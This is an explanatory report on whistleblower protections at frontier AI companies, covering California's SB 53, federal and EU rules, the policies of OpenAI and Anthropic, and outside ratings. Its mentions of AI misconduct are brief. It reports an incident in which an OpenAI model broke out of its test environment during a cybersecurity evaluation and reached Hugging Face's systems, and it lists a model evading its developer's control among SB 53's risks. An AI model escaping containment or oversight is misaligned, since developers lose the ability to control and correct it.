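# Why AI companies might voluntarily protect whistleblowers, and what they fear it would cost

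## What counts as whistleblower protection, and how much does the law already require?

Whistleblower protection means the laws, contracts and company policies that shield workers from punishment for reporting danger or wrongdoing at their organisation. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who makes such a report, whether inside or outside the organisation. The subject became prominent in AI in 2024, when staff of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, complained that their contracts stopped them from speaking about risks. The law sets a minimum that every company must meet, and any protection beyond that is voluntary.

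Suppose an engineer at a large AI company in San Francisco discovers, a week before a release, that her team skipped a safety test. The test measures how much the new model helps a user plan an attack with conventional explosives. The company has broken no law. It ran the test on earlier models but never promised it in its published safety documents, and it has told the public nothing false about the release.

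An employee with a concern can make an internal report to her manager, the compliance team or the board, or an external disclosure to a regulator, a legislator, an outside researcher, a journalist or the public. She probably has at-will employment, the usual American arrangement, under which either side may end the job at any time for any lawful reason. Firing her out of annoyance at her report may well be lawful, so her safety depends heavily on what the company has offered her.

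### What a company can offer her

Eight measures would change her position. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are:

1. A written non-retaliation promise. Retaliation is punishment for reporting, and it runs from dismissal and lost equity to a career that quietly stalls. With a bare promise, the company judges its own compliance and can rewrite the policy when it likes.
2. An anonymous reporting channel. A reporting channel is the route a company provides for internal reports, such as a hotline, a web form or a named officer. Anonymity is thin when only a handful of people knew about the test. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, warns that companies can probably work out who sent a report, especially if few staff have access to the channel.
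3. A recipient independent of management, such as a board committee or an outside ombudsman. In-house lawyers owe their duty to the company, and an executive who runs the channel may be the subject of the complaint.
4. Release from non-disparagement agreements. A non-disclosure agreement forbids a worker to reveal confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids her to criticise the company, even with public facts. OpenAI's exit contracts contained both until 2024, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, and the ban on criticism lasted for life.
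5. Secure vested equity. Vested equity is company shares or share rights that a worker has already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked by refusing to sign such a contract at nearly $2 million. A company can give up any power to cancel or freeze those shares.
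6. A stated right to external disclosure. The company names the outside bodies to which staff may take a concern, and says what confidential material they may bring.
7. Rights enforceable in court. The company writes its promises into the employment contract and lets the worker sue on them in open court, with no clause that forces her into private arbitration.
8. Published outcome figures. The company reports how many concerns it received, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who raised them still work there a year later.

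The ranking roughly follows how much the company gives up. It is loose, since a well-run hotline may do more for a whistleblower than an independent recipient with no power to act. Any firm can copy a sentence about non-retaliation without giving anything up, but a firm that habitually buries complaints would lose a lot by granting court-enforceable rights or publishing honest statistics. These protections are therefore candidates for what economists call a costly signal, an act that reveals something about a company because a worse company would lose too much by copying it.

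### The legal minimum in California

Most people who work on frontier models work in California, so the state's law matters more than any other. Its general whistleblower statute is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), a set of comments on a state-commissioned study, summarises the statute. It protects public and private employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation, either to a government agency or inside the company. It also forbids employers to adopt policies that prevent such reports. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation.

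Section 1102.5 does not protect the engineer, because she has no violation to report. Laws in Illinois and New York, and the federal law for civil servants, also cover dangers that break no law. Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that an activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", and the federal standard is similar.

Trade-secret law has the same gap. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer could not count on that immunity if she took the test logs to an official because the release seemed dangerous rather than unlawful.

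California narrowed the gap in September 2025 with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue.

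SB 53 protects "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The definition of catastrophic risk is demanding. The company's model must threaten to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also arise in one of three ways:

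- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

That list doesn't include conventional explosives, so the engineer is unprotected no matter how many people an attack might kill. It also doesn't cover a cyberattack that a human directs with the model's help. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the numerical threshold will itself deter people from reporting, because nobody can calculate in advance whether a novel hazard would injure 49 people or 51.

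The statute also leaves unclear which employees it covers. It defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Critical safety incidents include harmful theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and harmful loss of control over a model. The definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risk, and a court may have to choose. It excludes contractors, although AI companies often use them to probe models for dangerous behaviour. An analysis by the California Assembly lists their removal among the late amendments, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

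SB 53's transparency duties may be more useful to ordinary staff than its whistleblower provisions. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and make no materially false or misleading statements about that compliance. Breaching any of these duties violates state law, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports the breach, whether or not SB 53's own whistleblower provisions cover them. If the framework had promised the explosives test, the engineer's report would be protected.

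SB 53 prescribes the topics that a framework must address but leaves the choice of specific tests largely to the developer, so the company partly decides how much its own staff may safely report. Bullock and Arnold advised the state against protecting only reports of broken company policies, because companies would then have a reason to write weaker policies. SB 53 avoids the worst of that problem by also protecting reports of catastrophic risk, but companies still have that incentive for risks below the catastrophic threshold.

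California law also requires large developers to run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the person who reported monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in a report. The statute otherwise requires only that the process be "reasonable". It does not specify who should run the process or forbid the company from trying to identify who made an anonymous report.

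Good faith is enough to use this reporting channel, but a retaliation claim under SB 53 requires reasonable cause. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel as the law intends, lose her anonymity and her job, and have no claim under the statute.

A worker who qualifies has advantages in court. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order the company not to punish her while the case is pending, and an appeal does not suspend that order. If she wins, she can recover her lawyers' fees.

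Lawyers disagree about what else a whistleblower could recover under SB 53. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), two whistleblower lawyers object that the statute does not explicitly authorise compensation for economic loss or emotional distress. The Institute for Law & AI reads it as carrying over the Labor Code's existing remedies, including damages, and the statute's remedies do add to those available under other state laws. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, so any serious deterrent has to come from private lawsuits.

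SB 53 does not protect someone who goes to a journalist or the public, even when danger is imminent. A protected report doesn't guarantee a response either, because the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in if the company has broken no law.

### Federal and European rules

American federal law has no general protection for private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has legislated industry by industry, covering railway and food-plant workers among others, but not yet for AI. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud or violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. An employee who reported a skipped safety test would be protected only if the test bore on something the company had told investors.

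Even within securities law, protection depends on whom the worker tells first. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), a property company had dismissed a vice-president after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC. The Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation section of the Dodd-Frank Act, which offers double back pay and direct access to federal court, protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley still covers internal reports, but with a much shorter filing deadline and smaller awards.

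The ruling does not affect section 1102.5 or SB 53, both of which protect internal reports. Where it applies, a worker who reports only to her employer has a weaker claim than one who goes to the regulator. A company that wants to hear about problems before the regulator does therefore has a reason to promise extra protection to workers who report internally.

The European Union's rules are broader. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. The Institute for Law & AI regrets that SB 53 doesn't protect families, since spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. The directive also protects workers who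 go public in some circumstances, for example when they have reasonable grounds to believe that a breach poses an imminent danger to the public interest.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has applied the directive to reports of infringements of the Act. Like section 1102.5, the directive protects reports of breaches of law. But the AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and reduce systemic risks, so skipping a test is more likely to break the law in Europe than in California. A Californian company owes these protections to its staff in Dublin or Paris, but it is far less certain how much they help an engineer in San Francisco.

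### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main proposal before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would give the engineer much of the protection that California law does not. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let others steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The engineer's report would not have to allege a broken law or predict 50 casualties. Workers who won a retaliation claim could get their jobs back, with back pay and damages. The bill would also override non-disclosure, non-disparagement and arbitration agreements that would limit these rights.

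Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with an incident from July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether current law would have protected her. Under SB 53, she would have had to argue before it happened that the breakout threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion in property.

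The bill has not passed. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent. Any single senator can block a measure under that procedure, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), an overview dated 5 November, still describes the bill as pending.

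A Senate vote to begin work on the defence bill failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, and members of Congress were still bargaining over additions to the final text at the end of November. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and the legal minimum could rise or fall. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on safety rules for the most powerful models, would in its original form have replaced California's frontier safety law with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Its Democratic co-author is redrafting it to override only state laws that are less strict, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,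 2026).

### What remains voluntary in California

The table shows how far the law requires each of the eight measures for a large frontier developer in California at the start of December 2026. "Partly required" means the law requires the measure for some workers, subjects or recipients and leaves the rest to the company.

| Measure | Status | What the law compels, and what it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
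| Written non-retaliation promise | Partly required | The company may not punish protected reports and must notify covered employees of their SB 53 rights. Reports of lawful dangers below the catastrophic threshold have no such cover. |
| Anonymous reporting channel | Partly required | Covered employees must have one for catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53's transparency rules. Access for other staff and other subjects is the company's choice. |
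| Recipient independent of management | Partly required | Directors must see reports every quarter, and an accused director or officer is exempt from that sharing. Management may still run the channel. |
| Release from non-disparagement agreements | Partly required | Contracts may not block protected reports to government or inside the company. SB 53 does not free staff to criticise the company in public. |
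| Secure vested equity | Partly required | Taking equity to punish a protected report would be retaliation. SB 53 has no separate rule on vested equity. |
| Stated right to external disclosure | Partly required | Covered employees may go to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and the company must tell them so. Journalists, outside researchers and the public are not on the list. |
| Rights enforceable in court | Partly required | Employees can sue over retaliation for protected reports. Contractors and people who report other lawful dangers need a contractual right. |
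| Published outcome figures | Voluntary | From 2027 the Attorney General will publish yearly anonymised data on the covered-employee reports that office has reviewed. Companies need publish nothing about their own channels. |

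## Which protections have AI companies adopted, and what prompted them?

California requires large AI developers to run an internal reporting channel, but not to publish the policy that governs it. By January 2026, only two frontier AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published one. OpenAI did so after a public controversy over its contracts for departing employees, while Anthropic's reasons are less clear.

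### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep their vested equity. TechRepublic, a technology news site, noted that the equity could be worth far more than an employee's salary. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and remained free to talk. Colleagues who had signed could not criticise the agreement in public without risking their own equity, which helped keep it from becoming public.

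The terms became public in May 2024. On 18 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that he was "embarrassed". The company has since removed the requirement, according to The Information, a technology news outlet. In a later survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said its agreements contain no non-disparagement clauses, except where a worker and the company have promised not to criticise each other. It still uses confidentiality clauses, which can restrict what a former employee tells the public.

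About two weeks after Altman's post, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". They asked frontier AI companies to do four things:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of the company;
- create an anonymous process for taking concerns to the board, regulators and independent organisations;
- support a culture of open criticism, with an allowance for trade secrets;
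- end retaliation against whistleblowers.

They argued that existing law was inadequate because ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity" and many AI risks were not yet regulated, in a passage that The Washington Times (2024) quoted. The whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn was more hopeful, according to Whistleblower Network News. He thought that about 45 states, including California, recognise public-policy exceptions that should cover a developer with a valid concern about a catastrophe. But a worker could test that view only by suing after losing her job.

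In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that the company's non-disclosure agreements violated federal whistleblower protections, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that the agreements appeared to require staff to seek permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such disclosures. Nobody has disclosed whether the SEC acted on the complaint.

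Five senators also wrote to Altman. On 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked a technology company's chief executive about its whistleblower protections and questioned whether the federal government should intervene. Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024), a law firm summary, does not name the company, but the clauses it describes are OpenAI's.

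### OpenAI's two policies

OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). The company promised not to retaliate against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, even if the concern proved unfounded. The company also forbade staff to try to identify people who used its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line.

The policy was weak on safety because it listed AI safety concerns as reportable only where someone had broken a law, a regulation or a company policy. OpenAI referred complaints about product launches and other business decisions to the teams responsible for them. The engineer who found the skipped explosives test might therefore have had to take her complaint to the people who skipped it. The policy set no deadline for a reply, and OpenAI decided case by case whether to give feedback.

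OpenAI (2026) replaced that document on 12 January 2026 with a 13-page policy that would treat her better. The policy defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, so a skipped explosives test would count. It also covers interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. This goes beyond SB 53, which leaves out contractors, but OpenAI tells them to report misconduct to their own employer first unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or an emergency.

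The definition of retaliation is also broad, covering reduced responsibilities and deliberate isolation as well as dismissal. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management". That is understandable, since a company has to be able to criticise poor work, but a manager who wanted to punish someone quietly would probably describe the punishment as performance management.

OpenAI handles a report differently depending on whether it classes it as misconduct or as a safety concern. Staff can report misconduct to a manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, the security investigators or the Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. An investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved. After some cases, including retaliation complaints, the company may check on the person who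 made the report 30 to 45 days later.

The procedure for safety concerns has none of those deadlines. OpenAI prefers staff to raise these concerns in ordinary discussions of research and launches, but lets them escalate to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then consults subject experts and checks whether the right people are deciding with enough information. If it isn't satisfied that they are, it may take the matter to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation and promises only to tell the reporter when the review has ended.

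These procedures overlap. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks, as a safety concern, but lists intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, so a deliberate breach of the framework seems to count as both. If no policy required the explosives test, the engineer has only a safety concern, so she gets a promise against retaliation but no deadline or investigator.

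OpenAI staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without telling the company first. The 2024 policy mentioned only agencies that enforce laws. The new policy adds legislators, such as Congress, and links to the California Attorney General's hotline.

The list does not include journalists or independent researchers. OpenAI classes media leaks as misconduct, so it asks employees to report colleagues who talk to the press. It also treats taking documents out of its systems as theft unless the law protects the act. When it announced the policy, OpenAI defended the ban on revealing trade secrets by citing the technology's implications for national security. An appendix for the European Union acknowledges that the law there sometimes protects public disclosure, so an employee in San Francisco could be disciplined for a conversation with a reporter that would be lawful whistleblowing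 in Dublin.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) credits the company with real progress but finds large gaps:

- **Enforceability.** OpenAI does not present its promises as binding beyond what statutes already require. American technology companies usually keep at-will disclaimers in their contracts, which preserve management's discretion.
- **Appeals.** A reporter who disagrees with the outcome has no stated route to the board's safety committee.
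- **Accused executives.** The policy sets out no separate process for complaints about senior leaders.
- **Results.** OpenAI commits to no performance measures and no regular reporting on how staff use the system.

AIWI also notes that the policy omits several of SB 53's requirements, such as monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI must still meet these requirements, but an employee who reads only the policy would not learn about them.

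The 2026 policy also does not mention vested equity, the main means of pressure in the 2024 scandal. Its general terms do not name former employees, although the European appendix covers them. The main text no longer explicitly bans trying to identify anonymous reporters. Instead, OpenAI now states that it cannot access the hotline's metadata to identify them. That is a useful technical safeguard, but it would not stop a manager from guessing who made a report.

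### Anthropic's policy on breaches of its own safety rules

Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025 that is much narrower than OpenAI's. It covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how Anthropic will manage catastrophic risks from its models. Other policies, which Anthropic had not published, cover illegal conduct and ordinary misconduct.

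AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes how Anthropic's reporting channel works. Employees can report anonymously through software from NAVEX, an outside vendor. The reports go to executives: the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan at the time, or Anthropic's president if the complaint is about that officer. Research partners and outside evaluators also seem able to use the channel, although AIWI was still trying to establish its exact scope.

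Anthropic promised to check its compliance with the policy through ongoing monitoring and internal and external reviews, a promise OpenAI has not matched. AIWI calls the promise a first among frontier AI companies but had no details of what Anthropic would measure.

Anthropic revised the policy internally in February 2026 and posted the new version on 24 March. According to its log (Anthropic, 2026), the revision adds reporting channels, aligns the policy with version 3.0 of the RSP, and lets employees make informal inquiries about possible breaches. The last change may help most in practice, because someone who isn't sure whether a shortcut broke the rules can now ask before accusing a colleague.

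The policy protects reports about the RSP, so its reach changes whenever Anthropic rewrites the RSP. The company issued four versions between February and May 2026, and a fifth, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Some edits added duties that staff could report the company for breaching, such as version 3.2's requirement of regular briefings for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose Anthropic's board. Other edits removed duties. Reviewers for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticised version 3.0 for retreating from earlier commitments to pause development. Bullock and Arnold had warned California that rules protecting only reports of broken company policies have this weakness.

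The published document would probably not help the engineer, because none of the RSP's thresholds covers a skipped test for conventional explosives. According to Anthropic's transparency page (2026), the thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research and development.

An unpublished policy might still help a whistleblower. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, Anthropic answered that it protects people who raise credible safety concerns, even when no specific policy has been violated, and that this protection extends to former employees, contractors and people who assist whistleblowers. It also said its agreements contain no confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. AIWI likewise reports that Anthropic removed non-disparagement terms from its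 standard agreements and promised not to enforce old ones against employees who raise safety concerns. But outsiders can check the wording of only the part of the policy that covers the RSP.

### Companies that keep their policies private

In January 2026, AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not published a whistleblowing policy. Their public documents vary considerably.

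Google's public code of conduct lists where employees and contractors can raise concerns and prohibits retaliation. Google DeepMind cited it in the survey as a public whistleblowing policy, while acknowledging that several internal policies also apply. The Future of Life Institute did not accept the code as a substitute for the internal documents.

Meta's code of conduct likewise describes reporting channels and promises no retaliation. It refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy," but the institute's researchers could not find a public copy.

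xAI told the institute that its private policy covers violations of law and protects reports to a competent regulator. It listed no protection for reports about breaches of its own safety framework or about lawful dangers. By its own answers it also specifies no technical measures to conceal an anonymous reporter's identity, so its promise adds little to the legal minimum.

Mistral, the French developer, says it has a whistleblowing policy but has not published it, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, a page that tracks six firms. Microsoft has no rating on that page or in the Future of Life Institute's index.

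The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also addresses retaliation. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The code's listed signs of such a culture include telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy each year and not punishing people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. This is weaker protection than a contractual right. The research group METR (2026) notes that the code encourages signatories to explain their safety framework clearly to staff but does not require it. Employees can hardly report a breach of the framework if they don't know what it commits the company to.

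AIWI has tried to shame AI companies into publishing their whistleblowing policies. Its *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) announced that a campaign called "Publish Your Policies" would launch on Capitol Hill on 30 July 2025, backed by more than 30 organisations and experts, including Transparency International, the National Whistleblower Center and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

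AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that an AI company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign, even though AIWI had offered its help before and after the launch. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it. The Information also mentions the letter without naming the sender. The letter has not been published and the company has not replied, so the account depends on AIWI's word, and outsiders can't judge whether the company objected to the campaign's demand or to how AIWI approached its employees. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies.

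### How outsiders rate the policies

AIWI's tracker rates companies only on how open they are about their whistleblowing policies. A company reaches Level 0 if it discloses that a policy exists, Level 1 if it publishes the policy, and Level 2 if it also publishes evidence of how the system performs. That evidence could include the number of reports, what the company did about them, and the share of whistleblowers who later left the company. All six tracked companies reach at least Level 0, but none has reached Level 2. OpenAI reached Level 1 in 2024, and Anthropic did so in December 2025 with its partial policy.

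AIWI assessed the quality of OpenAI's 2024 policy against the EU's whistleblower directive and Transparency International's principles for internal reporting systems, and made 13 recommendations. The 2026 revision wholly or partly addressed eight, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical: a central role for Compliance in place of the legal team, a separate category for safety concerns, and deadlines for replies. Counting the deadlines is generous, since they appear in OpenAI's procedure for misconduct.

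The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria in five groups. The table gives the group scores for the five American companies. Of the Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0 overall and Alibaba scored 0.5.

| Criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels, access and coverage | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
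| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigation process | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Oversight and quality control of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall average | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The three leaders have nearly equal scores, all below half the available points. They score well on who may report, what they may report and what the company promises in return. They score poorly on whether someone competent and independent will investigate, and worst on whether the company checks that its system works. No company scored any points for measuring outcomes, letting reporters appeal or monitoring retaliation in the year after a case closes.

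These scores deserve some caution because the institute relied partly on companies' survey answers and gave credit for policies that outsiders cannot read. Google came first overall even though it scored 2 for accessibility. It also told the institute that it acknowledges reports within seven days and gives a final outcome within 90, but it scored 0 for prompt acknowledgement and 2 for feedback within three months, a contradiction that nobody can resolve without seeing the policy.

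The institute gave OpenAI 10 out of 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media, but that score looks wrong given the company's public policy. Neither the 2024 policy nor the general terms of its successor protects anyone who goes to a journalist. OpenAI had answered that it "broadly protected" external disclosures, but in its accompanying note it cited only government agencies.

For the institute's summer 2026 index, which used evidence up to 3 June, a panel of seven experts graded each company on governance and accountability. Three of the category's four indicators concern whistleblowing: whether the company's policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+, while xAI and Mistral failed.

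The report described Meta's policy scores as reasonable but criticized the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Transformer describes what looks like the same dispute. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, published a critical book about Facebook, the company used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting the book.

AIWI and the institute are not fully independent. AIWI used the institute's data to cross-check OpenAI's claims, and Russell backed AIWI's campaign and sat on the institute's 2026 panel. Their shared conclusion that the policies lack independent oversight is still persuasive, because anyone can confirm it from OpenAI's text.

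### What set off each change

| Company | Measure | Date | Apparent trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anonymous Integrity Line | April 2024 | None visible |
| OpenAI | End of the link between vested equity and non-disparagement | From May 2024 | Scandal |
| Anthropic | Removal of non-disparagement terms from standard agreements | 2024 | Probably the scandal at its rival |
| OpenAI | Three-page policy published | October 2024 | Scandal, then pressure from Congress and a complaint to the SEC |
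| Anthropic | Policy on RSP breaches published | December 2025 | None stated; a campaign was under way and SB 53 was about to take effect |
| OpenAI | 13-page policy published | January 2026 | Law, with a rival's move and the campaign as possible causes |
| Anthropic | Revised policy published | March 2026 | Its own rewrite of the RSP |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | No full policy published | As of January 2026 | None |

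The scandal is the most convincing trigger in the table. OpenAI dropped the equity condition after the public learned of it, and its chief executive immediately expressed embarrassment. The company probably would not have dropped it that month if Kokotajlo had signed and everyone else had kept quiet.

OpenAI dates its hotline to April 2024, before the scandal broke, so public anger cannot have prompted it. One AIWI page also gives April 2024 as the publication date of the first policy, but the policy itself is dated October 2024, and AIWI uses the October date elsewhere.

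Several events could have prompted OpenAI's 2026 revision, and its date isn't enough to tell which did. SB 53 took effect on 1 January, Anthropic had published its policy a few weeks earlier, and AIWI had sent OpenAI its criticisms. The Information presented the revision as OpenAI outdoing Anthropic. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the work before the criticisms arrived.

The policy's text is better evidence of what prompted it than its timing. It names California's law, SB 53, and links to the Attorney General's hotline, so the law clearly shaped part of it. But it also protects contractors and reports of lawful dangers outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which the law doesn't require, and it omits the monthly updates that the law requires. These differences suggest that documenting compliance was not the company's only purpose.

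Anthropic was under some pressure when it published its whistleblowing policy. SB 53 was two weeks from taking effect, the campaign was nearly five months old, and the Future of Life Institute had just given Anthropic 0 out of 10 for the policy's accessibility. The low mark probably didn't start the process, since Anthropic had told the institute that it expected to share more soon. Even so, AIWI's claim that Anthropic was the first company to publish "without regulatory or scandal-driven pressure" is too generous.

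Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI faced the same campaign and still published nothing comparable, so pressure alone doesn't explain what Anthropic did. The company's own outlook or interests probably made a difference. With only two companies that published and three that didn't, the dates aren't enough to establish whether its motive was concern for safety, a wish to look better than OpenAI, or a belief that protected staff are useful to the business. Published outcome figures would reveal more about motive, since no law requires them and no rival has yet produced any.

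## Does protecting people who report internally save a company money?

Protecting staff who report internally may save a company money, because a fault usually costs less to fix early than late. Evidence from other industries mostly fits that idea, but it is largely about accounting and fraud, and none of it proves that protection caused the savings. The business case is weakest for faults that mainly endanger the public, since an AI company may pay for only a small part of the harm its models do.

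### How a report saves money

The saving depends on several events happening in sequence, and the case of the engineer who found that an explosives test had been skipped shows how easily one of them can fail to happen.

An employee has to notice a fault before she can report it. She is better placed than her executives to notice a skipped test, because the people who skipped it have little reason to mention it and the finished model looks the same whether or not the test was run.

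She then considers what she could lose by speaking up. The company and the public get most of the benefit if the company listens, but she alone loses her job, her references and perhaps her shares if her manager takes offence. With so little to gain, she might keep quiet over even a small risk of retaliation. She might also keep quiet because she expects nobody to act, and a promise not to punish her doesn't change that expectation.

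When an employee reports a problem, the report has to reach someone who understands it and can delay a release. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, suggests an internal audit team as a contact point for whistleblowers. Such a team checks how well the company manages risk and answers to the board rather than to senior executives. Schuett concedes that internal audit slows work down, that executives can capture it, and that it depends on its members' ability to recognise bad practice.

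If an engineer reports a possible fault a week before release, fixing it is cheap. The safety team tests the model and, if the result is bad, adds a safeguard or delays the release. If the engineer stays silent, the company may learn of the fault from an attack, a lawsuit, a regulator or a newspaper. By then customers have built products on the model, so even withdrawing it is expensive.

A company can also receive a warning and fail to act on it. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* describes the case of MiMedx, an American medical company. In November 2016 two employees told corporate officials that the company was "channel stuffing", or shipping customers more than they need to book the revenue early. MiMedx denied the allegation and sued both employees, and they sued the company over retaliation. An internal investigation later confirmed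 the misconduct. MiMedx had to restate its accounts, and the SEC and the Justice Department opened investigations. Its spending on general and patent litigation rose from $1.2 million in the third quarter of 2016 to $3.5 million a year later, although patent disputes may explain part of the rise.

The two employees had given MiMedx the chance to correct its accounts before outsiders got involved. The company rejected their report, which lost it that chance and created evidence that its officials had known about the problem. A reporting channel can therefore leave a company worse off if its managers don't intend to act on the reports.

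### How often staff tips expose fraud

Fraud investigators have collected the most data on who notices wrongdoing first. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that its examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the cases. The median fraud cost $104,000, and the typical case lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

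An earlier edition, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022*, reported that organisations with hotlines had a median loss of $100,000 and caught the fraud after 12 months, compared with $200,000 and 18 months for those without.

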